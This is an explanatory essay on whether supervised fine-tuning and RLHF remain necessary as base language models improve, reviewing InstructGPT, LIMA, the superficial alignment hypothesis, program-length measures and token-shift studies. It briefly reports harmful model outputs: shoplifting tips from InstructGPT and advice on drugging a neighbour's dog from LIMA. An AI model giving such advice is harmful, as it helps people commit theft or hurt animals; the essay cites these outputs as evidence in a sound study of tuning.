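# Whether stronger pretrained language models still need supervised fine-tuning and RLHF to be aligned

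## The claim, and what tuning does to a pretrained model

A large language model is a computer program that takes in text and estimates what text comes next. Developers first train it on a huge body of writing, which is called pretraining. The resulting base model can continue a news story, a recipe or a piece of code but does not reliably do what a person asks. To make an assistant such as ChatGPT, developers train the base model further. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example requests paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), it learns to give answers that people tend to prefer. Both are forms of tuning, which here means any change to a base model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts) meant to make it an assistant.

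Some researchers argue that tuning adds little because the base model already has the knowledge and skills, a good prompt can bring them out, and better pretraining leaves less and less for tuning to do. Lin, Ravichander and colleagues (2023) make the claim cautiously in *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs*, writing that with a well-pretrained base model, SFT and RLHF "may not be as crucial for alignment as previously believed". If they are right, a page-long prompt could replace much of the expensive work of tuning. Whether they are right depends partly on what "alignment" and "necessary" mean, and partly on what tuning does to a model.

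### How developers make an assistant

During pretraining, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and training adjusts the weights to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. Over trillions of tokens, the model becomes very good at continuing text. *Position* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) lists the data usually used, which is mostly web pages, plus textbooks, academic papers, code and synthetic text. The procedure rewards likely continuations rather than correct or helpful answers, though a correct answer is often the likely one.

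The Allen Institute for AI has published every stage of one recent pipeline, so I use it as an example here. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes pretraining models with 7 and 32 billion parameters (weights) on up to 5.9 trillion tokens. Training continued on 100 billion tokens of more carefully chosen text, with an emphasis on mathematics, code and question answering, and then on long documents in a shorter stage.

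The stage of training on chosen text is called midtraining. *OctoThinker* (2025) traces the term, on hearsay, to an OpenAI job description from mid-2024. *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that the term has no standard definition and that the data often include instruction-formatted text. Ettinger and colleagues deliberately include instruction data and written-out reasoning to prepare the model for tuning. This complicates comparisons between "untuned" and "tuned" models. A 2025 base model may have trained on many requests with answers before the stage its developer calls tuning, so if newer base models behave more like assistants, that data may be the reason.

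SFT keeps the next-token objective but changes the training text. Each example pairs a request with a good answer, and a template adds special markers to open the user's turn and the assistant's. In an example that Chan and colleagues reproduce, the user wants university-level introductory statistics explained as if to a child, and the answer begins with a big bag of coloured candies. Training counts only the prediction errors in the answer. Chan and colleagues argue that because the text after the assistant's marker is always a successful answer, tuning makes such answers the likely continuation at that point.

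Preference tuning works from comparisons. People, or other language models standing in for them, look at several answers to the same request and mark which are better. In RLHF developers first use these judgments to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score r. For each pair of answers the reward model's training loss is

−log σ(r(better) − r(worse)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. A score gap of 2, for example, amounts to a prediction that a person would pick the better answer 88% of the time. The assistant then generates answers, the reward model scores them, and reinforcement learning makes the high-scoring ones more probable. Developers subtract a penalty from the score, proportional to the logarithm of how much likelier the answer has become than it was after SFT. Without some such brake, training drifts towards answers that the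 reward model overrates. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) does without the separate reward model: it adjusts the assistant's weights directly, to widen the gap in log-probability between the preferred answer and the rejected one.

A program can check some answers automatically, such as whether a sum is correct or whether a response follows an exact formatting rule. *Tulu 3* (2024) added a final stage that uses such checks, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), after SFT and preference tuning. The stages and their order vary between models. *Represented but misread* (2026) lists SFT, DPO and RLVR for the open model OLMo 2, but SFT, reinforcement learning, DPO and a last alignment stage for Apertus 1.5. One version of Olmo 3 skips SFT and goes straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. A developer can therefore drop SFT, or RLHF in its original form, and still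 tune the model quite heavily, so the claim worth testing is about tuning as a whole.

Developers also remain interested in tuning. According to *A Primer in Post-Training Reasoning Data* (2026), the stages after pretraining have become increasingly important with the rise of models that write out long reasoning before they answer. That claim is about capabilities, though, and is little evidence of whether a base model needs tuning to be polite or safe.

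### One short request, with and without tuning

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) includes a prompt that defines "serendipity" and then asks for a sentence using the word. GPT-3, OpenAI's base model with 175 billion parameters, produced a new and slightly wrong definition, followed by "Use the word in a sentence." It then produced another definition with the same request, and then a third. This output is useless as an answer, but it is a reasonable continuation, because the prompt looks like a line from a vocabulary worksheet and worksheets have more lines.

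The tuned version restated the definition and then described a woman called Lori who moves to a new city, starts looking for work and by serendipity stumbles on the perfect opening. It did the task, at some length. The person whom OpenAI paid to write a model answer needed one sentence. (Ouyang and colleagues chose the request from a small set to show a range of tasks, but they did not hand-pick the outputs.)

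Lin and colleagues list four habits of base models: repeating themselves, making up extra questions, adding background that nobody asked for, and answering in a form that people find incoherent or unhelpful. In one sample output, GPT-3 was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. It wrote and answered its own question about socks, then did the same with one about the true flavour of the awakened mind. Fortune (2022) similarly warned that a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old might well yield more phrases like the request. Base models also run on because they have no signal for where an answer ends. The SFT item about statistics closes with an end marker, so a model that trains on such items learns to stop.

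### Why tuning became standard

Work by Ouyang and colleagues settled the matter for most developers. They took GPT-3 in three sizes (1.3, 6 and 175 billion parameters) and hired about 40 contractors as labelers. The labelers wrote good answers for SFT (about 13,000 training prompts) and ranked four to nine model outputs per prompt to train a reward model (33,000 prompts). Reinforcement learning against that reward model used another 31,000 prompts. Most of the prompts came from OpenAI's own customers. The team called the tuned models InstructGPT and tested them on prompts from customers whose data was not used in training.

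Labelers preferred the outputs of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT's outputs in 85% of comparisons, give or take 3 points.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried giving GPT-3 a few-shot prompt, a prefix with worked examples meant to get it to follow instructions. The tuned model still won against this prompted GPT-3 71% of the time, give or take 4 points, so the prompt closed part of the gap but left most of it. According to a footnote, two authors each spent an hour with GPT-3 to find their two best prefixes, and the team kept the one whose outputs scored highest with the reward model. That is a fair first attempt in a paper about something else, but it doesn't show how far a base model can get with the best possible prompt, and GPT-3 was a base model from 2020.

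The tuned models' advantage held with different prompts and different labelers. The original test prompts came from people who were already using early InstructGPT models, which probably put GPT-3 at a disadvantage, but the tuned models also won on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3. The team left the prompted GPT-3 out of that second test because those prompts already suited the base model. Labelers who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had.

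Tuning took far less compute than pretraining. SFT of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days and the reinforcement learning took 60, against 3,640 for pretraining GPT-3. (A petaflop/s-day is a day's work at a million billion operations per second.) On 27 January 2022 OpenAI announced that InstructGPT models were now the default on its paid service. The announcement, *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), offers an interpretation that sceptics of tuning would share. It says that tuning "unlocks" capabilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out by prompting, and that tuning can teach the model little that is new because it uses less than 2% of the compute and data of pretraining.

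### What "aligned" and "necessary" can mean

Ouyang and colleagues call a model aligned if it is helpful, honest and harmless. A model can have some of these qualities without the others, so it helps to separate two senses of alignment. The narrow sense is assistant behaviour, which means following instructions helpfully, clearly and politely. The wider sense covers values and safety, which means refusing to do harm, staying honest and keeping within limits, even when someone pressures the model to do otherwise.

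InstructGPT shows why assistant behaviour should be distinguished from values and safety. One prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 failed in its usual way, by listing more questions of the same kind, such as how to get away with murder. InstructGPT answered the question, suggesting choosing a quiet corner, switching bar codes, and befriending or bribing an employee. Its answer is much better as assistant behaviour, but worse for values and safety than GPT-3's list of questions.

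The toxicity tests show the same pattern. Ouyang and colleagues had models complete sentences and scored the results automatically, with higher scores for more toxic text. With an instruction to be respectful, the largest InstructGPT scored 0.196 and GPT-3 scored 0.233. With no instruction, the two scored about the same (0.234 and 0.231). With an instruction to be as biased and offensive as possible, InstructGPT scored 0.400 and GPT-3 scored 0.285. The tuned model followed both instructions more closely. This was partly by design, because the labelers put helpfulness to the user first during training and the team left refusals for later work. Ouyang and colleagues also acknowledge that they aligned the model to the preferences of a few dozen contractors and of the researchers who wrote the contractors' instructions, and they decline to call these preferences "human values".

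"Necessary" is also ambiguous. It can mean that no other method works at all, a claim that a single prompt would refute if it turned a base model into a usable assistant. It can also mean that no other method works as well. Testing that requires comparing a tuned model with a well-prompted version of the same base model, and the answer may differ from task to task. Lin and colleagues, who argue for a prompt with a few worked examples as the alternative, still allow that tuning may be needed for coding, mathematics and interactive agents.

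"Necessary" can also mean that no other method is as practical, which depends mostly on cost. Tuning takes processors, data and human annotators, and in 2023 Lin and colleagues considered this out of reach for ordinary laboratories when a model has more than 30 billion parameters. A prompt needs none of these, but it takes up context space in every request, and storing its computation for reuse removes only some of the expense. A company with a hundred million users and a graduate student with one borrowed machine could therefore reasonably disagree about whether tuning is necessary, even if they agreed about every experiment.

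### The claim as an argument

Put together, the case against the need for tuning has five premises:

1. Pretraining supplies the knowledge and skills that an assistant uses.
2. What tuning adds to them is small.
3. A prompt or a decoding method (a way of choosing among the model's predicted tokens) can supply that small addition without any change of weights.
4. The addition shrinks as pretraining improves.
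5. The scores that researchers use to show all this measure alignment.

The premise about knowledge and skills is the least controversial, and OpenAI already assumes most of it when it talks of unlocking. But the premise is harder to test than it looks. Chan and colleagues point out that a good textbook deliberately includes wrong answers to explain why they are wrong. A base model that continues a question with a wrong answer may be predicting such a page, so the mistake is poor evidence that it lacks the skill. For the same reason, a correct answer is poor evidence that the model was aiming to be correct.

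Whether tuning is "small" depends on what is measured. InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used about 1.6% as much compute as pretraining. For the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues report about 9 days of tuning, including repeated runs to find good settings, after about 47 days of pretraining and midtraining. Neither figure measures how much the model's behaviour changed, and tuning that takes little compute can change it a lot, as the serendipity example shows. Other people count the examples that tuning needs (LIMA, a 2023 paper, used 1,000) or the share of output tokens that it alters.

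A prompt might be unable to produce even a small addition. A habit of refusing dangerous requests could be a very small part of a model, and a user could still override it with a longer prompt. The third premise therefore needs its own evidence, and it may well hold for assistant behaviour but fail for values and safety.

Without the premise about improvement, the rest of the argument could hold for the base models of 2023 but would not support a prediction about those of 2027. Chan and colleagues give a reason to doubt that premise. Better pretraining makes a model better at predicting text, including flawed reasoning, but does not change the goal from plausible text to good answers. A defender can reply that a stronger predictor also needs less of a hint to infer that a helpful answer should come next, and both points could be true. Midtraining complicates the question, because a developer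 who moves instruction data into the base model's training makes later tuning look less important without showing that the model could do without such data.

All the other premises depend on the one about scores, because the result of every experiment on the question is a number. For InstructGPT, the main number was how often labelers preferred one output to another. A high preference rate is decent evidence of assistant behaviour, but on the grocery-store prompt, a labeler who judged by helpfulness alone would have chosen the shoplifting tips.

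## How much is left to add after pretraining

The easiest way to find out how much tuning adds is to tune a model very little and see what sort of assistant results. In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) did this by applying SFT with 1,000 examples to LLaMA, Meta's 65-billion-parameter base model, without preference data or reinforcement learning.

They called the idea behind the experiment the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model learns its knowledge and capabilities almost entirely during pretraining, and that alignment teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used" with users. On this view, a base model can already write in many styles, from a forum rant to a chemistry textbook, and tuning trains it to write like a helpful assistant. If so, a fairly small set of examples should be enough to tune it. The experiment tests this prediction, which is narrower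 than the hypothesis.

### A thousand examples

Most of the training examples came from the web. The team picked 400 highly rated answers from Stack Exchange, 200 wikiHow articles and 150 stories from a Reddit writing forum. They wrote another 200 answers themselves, in the even tone of an assistant, and took the last 50 examples from an existing collection of language tasks. Thirteen of the prompts were toxic or malicious to some degree, and the researchers wrote full or partial refusals for them.

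Crowd workers then compared answers from the new model, also called LIMA, with those from other assistants on 300 prompts. They rated LIMA's answer as equal or better in 43% of comparisons with GPT-4, 46% with Anthropic's Claude, 58% with Google's Bard and 65% with DaVinci003, an OpenAI model tuned with RLHF. These figures include ties, which makes LIMA look a little better. The workers preferred GPT-4's answer in the remaining 57% of its comparisons with LIMA.

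LIMA's result against DaVinci003 is not clear evidence against RLHF, because the two models were built on different base models and LIMA's, LLaMA, may have been the better one. Only one opponent, a reproduction of Alpaca, shared LIMA's base model. The team tuned it on 52,000 examples, and it also tended to lose to LIMA, which is good evidence that 1,000 carefully prepared examples can beat 52,000 less careful ones. Zhou and colleagues did not compare LIMA with the same LLaMA model trained with RLHF, the experiment that would have settled how much RLHF adds.

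"LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" tested whether more of the same kind of data helps. The average grade that ChatGPT gave the answers of a smaller, 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model stayed flat as the number of filtered Stack Exchange examples increased up to sixteenfold. Removing the quality filter lowered the grade by half a point on a scale from 1 to 6. More varied prompts also seemed to help, but that comparison was between data from two websites that differ in other ways.

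All of LIMA's training examples were single exchanges, and in 6 out of 10 live conversations the model failed to follow the prompt within three turns. The team then added 30 dialogues to the training set and tuned LLaMA again. Failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Zhou and colleagues take this as support for the hypothesis, since 30 examples could hardly teach a model to converse from scratch. That seems right, but the model conversed poorly without those examples, so even a very small addition can be necessary for a good assistant.

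LIMA was weaker on safety, responding safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When one user asked what to slip into the food of a neighbour's barking dog, LIMA recommended an antihistamine and explained how to give it. "LIMA: Less Is More for Alignment" warns that an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak response, and that good examples take a lot of mental effort to write.

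LIMA is also a tuned model, so its success cannot show that tuning is unnecessary. It does show that in 2023 a strong base model needed surprisingly little SFT to produce single answers that people liked. This is weaker evidence for the full hypothesis. A model might learn a new skill from a few examples, which would make the corollary true but the hypothesis false. And a model that has learned mostly organisation will do well on a test if its prompts call mostly for well-organised answers.

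### What more examples buy

In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) tuned base models from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families on sets of 100 to several thousand examples. They then tested the models on tasks that have right answers. The tasks were grade-school maths word problems (GSM8K), instructions that a program can check, such as writing only in lowercase (IFEval), coding, and questions that take several steps to answer.

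On every task the score followed a power law,

P ∝ D^(1/b),

where P is the score, D the number of tuning examples and b a constant fitted to each curve. A power law has no plateau, though every further gain costs more data than the last. If b were 5, for instance, doubling the examples would raise the score by 15%, and ten times as many would raise it by 58%. (Accuracy cannot pass 100%, so the law has to break down somewhere.) Larger models in a family gained more from extra examples than smaller ones did.

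To see what was improving, the team had GPT-4o sort the wrong answers of Llama 3 models by type of error. Formatting errors stopped falling after about 100 training examples, as the superficial alignment hypothesis predicts. Reasoning and arithmetic errors kept falling with 1,000 examples and with the full training set. A user who glanced at an answer from the model trained on 100 examples could easily think the model was ready, because the answer was formatted correctly.

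People can make the same mistake with a formal evaluation. Raghavendra and colleagues tuned one copy of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on LIMA's general examples and another on 1,000 examples from GSM8K's training set. The maths copy solved 46.5% of the test problems and the LIMA copy 14.7%. But when GPT-4o was asked to pick the better answer, using the prompt from the LIMA study, it chose the LIMA copy 84.4% of the time and the maths copy 0.24% of the time. Preference rates do not always mislead, since GPT-4o favoured the more accurate copy on the multi-step questions. They were nearly useless on maths, though, and they were the main evidence for LIMA.

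The other part of the hypothesis concerns knowledge. The team collected 100 news events that happened after March 2023, when the pretraining data of their Llama 3 model ended. For each event, they wrote a direct question (which artist had the most streams on Spotify in 2023?) and one that required a further step (who is that artist's father?). After SFT on the events, the base model answered 65% of the direct questions and 37% of the two-step questions correctly. A copy that they had first tuned on older multi-step questions scored 81% and 55%.

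Tuning can therefore insert new facts. This refutes only a strict form of the hypothesis, because Zhou and colleagues wrote "almost entirely" and a hundred news items are very few compared with what a model learns in pretraining. A second version of the test is stronger evidence against the hypothesis, because it shows that tuning also improved the model's use of facts it was given. The researchers placed the relevant event in the prompt, so neither model had to remember anything. The base model answered only 34% of the two-step questions correctly, while the copy tuned for reasoning answered 71%.

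These results don't prove that tuning created the ability to reason. A base model that solves a type of problem one time in seven already has some of the skill, and more examples might raise its score just by making it use that skill more reliably. The study also covers only SFT, so it doesn't measure how much RLHF or other reinforcement learning would add.

### Drawing out a skill is not the same as changing style

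Nathan Lambert, first author of *Tulu 3*, accepts half of the hypothesis in his 2025 essay for the Interconnects newsletter, *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. He thinks tuning mostly extracts and amplifies useful behaviour that the base model already has, which he calls elicitation. He compares it to a Formula 1 season, in which a team starts with a new chassis and engine, spends the year improving aerodynamics and other systems, and can gain more in that year than it does from one chassis to the next. In his example, a second round of work on the open model OLMoE raised its average score after tuning from 35 to 48 while leaving most of the pretraining unchanged.

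Lambert, however, rejects the word "superficial". Reinforcement learning on some maths problems can turn an untuned base model into one that writes out long chains of reasoning and scores higher on logic puzzles and competition mathematics. The pieces of that behaviour were probably in the pretraining data, but working through a problem for several pages is more than a change of tone. He thinks some of the intuitions in LIMA are right, but for the wrong reasons. A few thousand examples raise scores on the chat benchmarks that academics used in 2023, but those gains do not always carry over to harder tasks.

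The obvious objection is that developers have also taught skills by tuning on very large numbers of examples. OpenMathInstruct 2 kept getting better results with up to 14.3 million of them. Lambert replies in an essay for Interconnects that most of the gain came early in that training, and that reinforcement learning on a few thousand prompts can now improve results well beyond it. This is a good argument that elicitation is efficient, but a weaker argument that nothing new is being taught, and Lambert concedes that it is hard to tell when a skill is entirely new. He advises that it is often safer to assume the model was exposed to the skill in pretraining, which is a sensible rule for an engineer but not evidence that it was.

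One way to separate style from skill is to limit which part of the model may change. *Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (2025) changes only the output layer. A language model's earlier layers turn the text so far into a list of numbers h, and the output layer uses a table of weights W to turn h into a score for every possible next token. Chen, Perin and colleagues froze everything that produces h and added a correction ΔW to W, so that the scores became (W + ΔW)h. They trained ΔW to imitate the tuned model's token probabilities. They define anything ΔW learns as superficial, because the model still computes h in the same way.

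They tested Llama 2 in two sizes against the chat version that Meta had tuned. The larger model, with 13 billion parameters, gave these results:

| | Base model | Tuned by Meta | New output layer only | Tuned on LIMA's examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K problems solved | 6.6% | 32.4% | 22.6% | 11.4% |
| True and informative answers (TruthfulQA) | 23% | 71% | 55% | 51% |
| Unsafe answers to harmful requests | 80% | 0% | 0% | 82% |
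| Toxicity score (lower is better) | 0.85 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.91 |

Across both model sizes, the new output layer recovered all of the safety and toxicity gains, 78% of the gain in truthfulness and 58% of the gain in maths. One of the maths problems asks for the total price of some pastries. The base model added up three prices per dozen, ignored the quantities and answered $203. With the new output layer, it wrote much the same steps as the tuned model and got $204, $160 and $330, but added them up to $894. The tuned model gave the correct total, $694. Chen and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to reasoning and the use of context. This example fits that explanation, but a single problem is weak evidence.

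The last column of the table is a reason for caution about using LIMA as a recipe. Fine-tuning on its 1,000 examples did not make Llama 2 less likely to answer harmful requests, and in the 7-billion-parameter version the rate of unsafe answers rose from 66% to 84%. Thirteen examples with refusals were evidently too few, even though much of the safety that Meta's tuning added was "superficial" enough for an output layer to hold. That output layer learned when to refuse by copying a model that Meta had already tuned. Chen and colleagues therefore showed where a model can store refusal behavior, but they did not show that a base model would refuse without instruction.

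### Measuring the addition in bits

The papers in this dispute use different measures. Zhou and colleagues counted examples, Chen and colleagues restricted the weights, and Lin and colleagues pointed to a prompt that changes no weights. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues, 2026) puts all of these on one scale, the length of a computer program.

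They start with a task T, which consists of a supply of inputs and a rule for scoring the outputs. The complexity of the task at a target score δ, for someone who has a model with weights θ, is

C(T at δ | θ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that scores at least δ on T when it can use θ.

The same quantity without the model is C(T at δ). Solving 90% of grade-school maths problems from scratch would presumably take a very long program, which would have to handle English as well as arithmetic. A good base model can already do most of this, so the program may need little more than a prompt. The difference between the two lengths is the information that the model contains about the task. In these terms, the superficial alignment hypothesis is the claim that many useful tasks need a long program without a pretrained model and a short one with it.

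There are three ways to write a short program. The program can carry a few training examples and tune the model on them when it starts, before answering any questions. It can carry a small set of extra weights, called an adapter, that somebody trained beforehand. Or it can carry just a prompt, such as Lin and colleagues' URIAL, and put it in front of every question.

The length includes the Python script and everything it contains, but not standard software libraries. The researchers measure examples and prompts by their size after compression by the model itself. A token to which the model gives probability p adds −log₂ p bits, so a token with probability one half adds 1 bit and one with probability close to 1 adds almost nothing. An example therefore adds length only to the extent that the model fails to predict it.

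The experiments used SmolLM3, with 3 billion parameters, and Olmo 3, with 7 and 32 billion. On their own, the base models solved between 2.6% and 29.6% of GSM8K. A program of 4,358 bits, or about 545 bytes, raised the 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 to 72.2%. Most of those bits are probably overhead. The best programs of this length usually relied on a prompt, and the script that runs a prompt takes up 3,704 bits, which would leave about 650 for the compressed prompt. In English-to-French translation, a program of 3,992 bits raised the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3's BLEU score, which is based on overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4.

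Following instructions required longer programs, and all three models reached their best IFEval scores with programs slightly longer than 10 million bits, or 1.25 megabytes. That is the size of a long book, which is still tiny next to the terabytes of pretraining text. In general, the best short programs used prompts, the best medium-length ones used small training sets, and the best long ones used adapters.

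Vergara-Browne and colleagues use these curves to answer the critics. Raghavendra and colleagues had taken the hypothesis to mean that performance should level off after a few examples. A definition that includes a target score doesn't imply this, because a higher target may require any amount of information. The 32-billion-parameter Olmo 3 could reach 78.4% on GSM8K with a program of 1.2 million bits, and the last 6 points took about 275 times as much information as everything before them. Both sides can accept this result, since defenders focus on how little information the model needed for most of its score and critics on how much it needed for the rest.

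Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply to Chen and colleagues that an output layer is a poor measure of what is superficial, partly because it is not small. In the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2, it has about 131 million weights, or 2 billion bits at the usual precision. When they trained only the output layer of Olmo 3, the resulting programs were longer and less accurate than their own. They also see no reason to count knowledge as superficial only if a single layer can extract it. A short prompt adds very little information, but it can lead a model to reason step by step, which changes the processing in every layer.

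They then examined how full tuning changes the curves. The base version of the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 needed a program of 5 million bits to reach its best score on GSM8K and 25 million bits to reach its best score on IFEval. The base version of SmolLM3 needed 50 billion bits, or about 6 gigabytes, before its GSM8K score levelled off. With the tuned versions, lengthening the program beyond about 10,000 bits hardly changed the scores. On this evidence, tuning lets someone who simply types a question get performance that previously required a long program, which is most of what matters to an ordinary user of an assistant.

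Tuning also raised the best scores. SmolLM3 went from 58.4% to 82.8% on GSM8K and from 49.6% to 70.5% on IFEval, and no program that the team tried on the base model came close to the higher figures. Tuning therefore seems to have added new ability rather than uncovered what the base model already had. However, the tuning data for both models included training material for both benchmarks, which may explain part of the gain and part of the flat curves. The team ran two other tasks to avoid this problem. The team also counts pretraining as finished before midtraining begins, and SmolLM3 went through 3.2 trillion tokens of midtraining between the two measurements, so the whole difference cannot be attributed to tuning alone.

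No procedure can compute the shortest program, so every length the researchers report is an upper bound. They also could not estimate C(T at δ) without a model, so they never measured how much information the base model holds. They do not define how short a program must be to count as short. The revised hypothesis is only that "many" tasks have short programs, so a single task without one does not refute it.

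The length of a program also doesn't measure the work needed to find it. To train an adapter for GSM8K, the team used 395,000 maths examples but counted only the finished adapter towards the program's length. For IFEval, they needed correct answers to train on, and got them from a version of Olmo 3 that its developers had already trained by reinforcement learning to follow this kind of instruction. The resulting program is short and runs on a base model, but the team needed another model that had already been tuned to produce it.

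The new version of the hypothesis is easier to defend than the old one, largely because it claims less. Zhou and colleagues said that tuning teaches format, while Vergara-Browne and colleagues say only that adapting a model takes few bits, whatever those bits do. They call models "adapted" to a task rather than "aligned" to avoid implying anything about AI safety. The bit counts are decent evidence that pretraining supplies most of what a model needs to do sums, translate and follow simple instructions. But they are not evidence that the few bits adaptation adds are unimportant, since a program that makes a model refuse every request could be as short as one that makes it comply.

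### RLHF as reweighting

For RLHF there is an exact formula for what ideal training would add. Suppose that training maximises

average reward − β × KL(tuned ‖ base),

where r(y) is the reward for an answer y, and β sets the size of the penalty for change. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the logarithm of how much likelier an answer has become, averaged over the tuned model's answers. If the two models are identical, it is zero.

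The best possible tuned model for a given prompt is then

tuned(y) = base(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. The proof is short, and *Agentic Monte Carlo* (2026) sets it out. Call the right-hand side the target. A line of algebra turns the quantity to be maximised into β log Z − β × KL(tuned ‖ target). Training has no influence on the first term, and the second is at its best, zero, only when the tuned model equals the target.

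So ideal RLHF multiplies each of the base model's probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) compares this to updating a belief, with the base model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. A large β corresponds to weak evidence, so the probabilities change little. Where SFT comes first, the SFT model replaces the base model in the formula.

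A language model gives at least a tiny probability to every string of tokens, including every correct proof and every polite refusal. An answer with zero probability under the base model would still have zero probability after tuning, but since no answer has zero probability, this isn't evidence for the superficial alignment hypothesis. It is more useful to measure how probable the good answers were before tuning.

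Suppose a base model gives an acceptable answer to a prompt 20% of the time, and the developer wants 95%. Suppose also that all acceptable answers have the same reward and all unacceptable ones have the same lower reward. Tuning then makes each acceptable answer 4.75 times as probable, a change of 2.25 bits, and each unacceptable answer one-sixteenth as probable, a change of −4 bits. The average change over the tuned model's answers is 0.95 × 2.25 − 0.05 × 4, or about 1.9 bits. If the base model gives an acceptable answer only 0.1% of the time, acceptable answers must become 950 times as probable, and the average change is 9.2 bits.

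A developer could also leave the weights unchanged, draw n answers and keep the best. If each answer has probability p of being acceptable, all n fail with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A 95% chance of at least one acceptable answer takes 14 draws when p is 20% and 2,995 when p is 0.1%. If answers are graded only as acceptable or unacceptable, this procedure gives the same distribution as the formula, as long as it picks at random among the acceptable ones.

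| Acceptable answers from the base model | KL divergence to reach 95% | Draws to reach 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.9 bits | 14 |
| 0.1% | 9.2 bits | 2,995 |

Between the two rows, the divergence grows about fivefold and the number of draws more than two-hundredfold. For a company with many users, 14 draws per request would be expensive but possible, while 2,995 would be impractical. A success rate of 0.1% is not unusual, since a model that gets each step of a ten-step task right half the time completes the whole task about once in a thousand attempts. Whether tuning is "only" reweighting therefore matters less in practice than it sounds, because a large enough reweighting can turn a useless model into a useful one.

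Real training only approximates the formula. It runs for a limited time and can reach only distributions that the model's weights can represent. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) adds that an explicit KL penalty often gives much the same result in practice as stopping once the model has moved a set distance from the pretrained model. The arithmetic is best taken as a rough estimate of how much is left to add after pretraining.

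The 1.9 bits also leave out the most important ingredient, the knowledge of which of the 14 answers is best. They measure how far the model's answers move, but not in which direction. If a base model is polite in half of its answers and rude in the other half, making it always polite takes the same divergence as making it always rude. The direction comes from the reward. InstructGPT got it from the contractors' rankings, LIMA from the researchers who chose and wrote the 1,000 examples, and the new output layer for Llama 2 from Meta's tuned model.

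A base model very likely holds a good deal of information about what people prefer, because pretraining text is full of people praising, correcting and complaining about each other's answers. Defenders of prompting can cite this, but the same text also contains the preferences of trolls, con artists and people who like to be flattered. Someone still has to specify which preferences the model should follow, through a prompt, a set of examples or a reward.

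## Whether tuning changes only style

The reweighting arithmetic measures how much tuning changes a model's answers, but not where in an answer the changes occur. If they occur mostly in greetings, headings and polite endings, the superficial alignment hypothesis is right in its plainest sense. Lin and colleagues checked this by comparing tuned models with their base models, token by token.

### The token-shift test

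The tuned model first writes a complete answer to a request by greedy decoding, which means taking the most probable token at every step. For each token in that answer, the researchers then give the base model the request plus everything the tuned model wrote before that token, and look up where the token stands in the base model's ranking of possible next tokens.

A position counts as unshifted if the base model ranks the tuned model's token first, marginal if it ranks the token second or third, and shifted if it ranks the token lower.

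Over 1,000 requests, the base version of the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 ranked 77.7% of the chat version's tokens first and 92.2% among its top three. Lin and colleagues also compared Llama 2 with Vicuna and Mistral with Mistral-Instruct, two pairs of the same size in which the tuned model had only been through SFT. They put the share of shifted tokens at 5% to 7% in all three pairs. (The 92.2% leaves 7.8%, so the range is approximate.)

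Many of the shifted tokens open an answer politely ("Thank", "Hello") or introduce a list ("Here"). Others are used to hedge or refuse ("However", "cannot", "sorry"). Another frequent token, "Rem", begins the word "Remember", which introduces a closing reminder. Most of the words that carry information were at unshifted positions. In one example the answer is a dog breed, and the base model's top choices included "Chihuahua" and most of the details about the dog's weight and length.

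The shifts also fade over the course of an answer. Soon after the fifth token, the tuned model's choice is on average among the base model's top five, and near the end the base model gives it a probability close to 1. Lin and colleagues conclude that tuning mainly teaches a model the language style of an assistant, while the knowledge comes from the base model. This led them to try a prompt in place of tuning.

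### What the agreement leaves out

In this test, "already there" means only that the base model can predict the next word of a good answer when somebody else has written the answer up to that point. The model never has to write a whole answer by itself.

If the base model generated text on its own, it would diverge from the tuned model at the first token where their top choices differ. The two disagree at 22.3% of positions. If those disagreements were spread evenly, the first would come at the fourth or fifth token on average, and the chance that both models write the same first 20 tokens would be about 0.6%. The disagreements cluster near the beginning, so the real split probably comes even sooner. After it, the base model might write a second question about dogs, but the test doesn't show this because it gives the base model the tuned model's text again at the next position.

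This also explains some of the fading. By the hundredth token, the base model is continuing from 99 tokens of a polite, well-organised answer, which is a fairly good prompt. Lin and colleagues can fairly take this as a sign that a base model is easy to steer, which is a reason to expect prompting to work. It is weaker evidence that tuning does little, because the tuned model wrote the text that steered the base model.

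Some of the agreement is not specific to assistants, because any two competent language models should agree on a large share of tokens. Much of any text is easy to predict, such as the second half of a long word or the "of" in "a lot of". Rank is also a coarse measure, because a token that the base model puts first counts as unshifted whether its probability is 30% or 99%. At 30%, a model that samples its answers would usually pick a different token.

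The bigger problem is that the count treats every token alike. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) give the analogy of a weak chess engine that may agree with a strong one on 95% of moves, though working out which of the other moves to change, and how, could be very complicated. The same problem arises in arithmetic. In the pastry example from the previous section, Llama 2 with a new output layer wrote much the same steps as the tuned model but got the total wrong, and the two answers would be nearly identical by token count.

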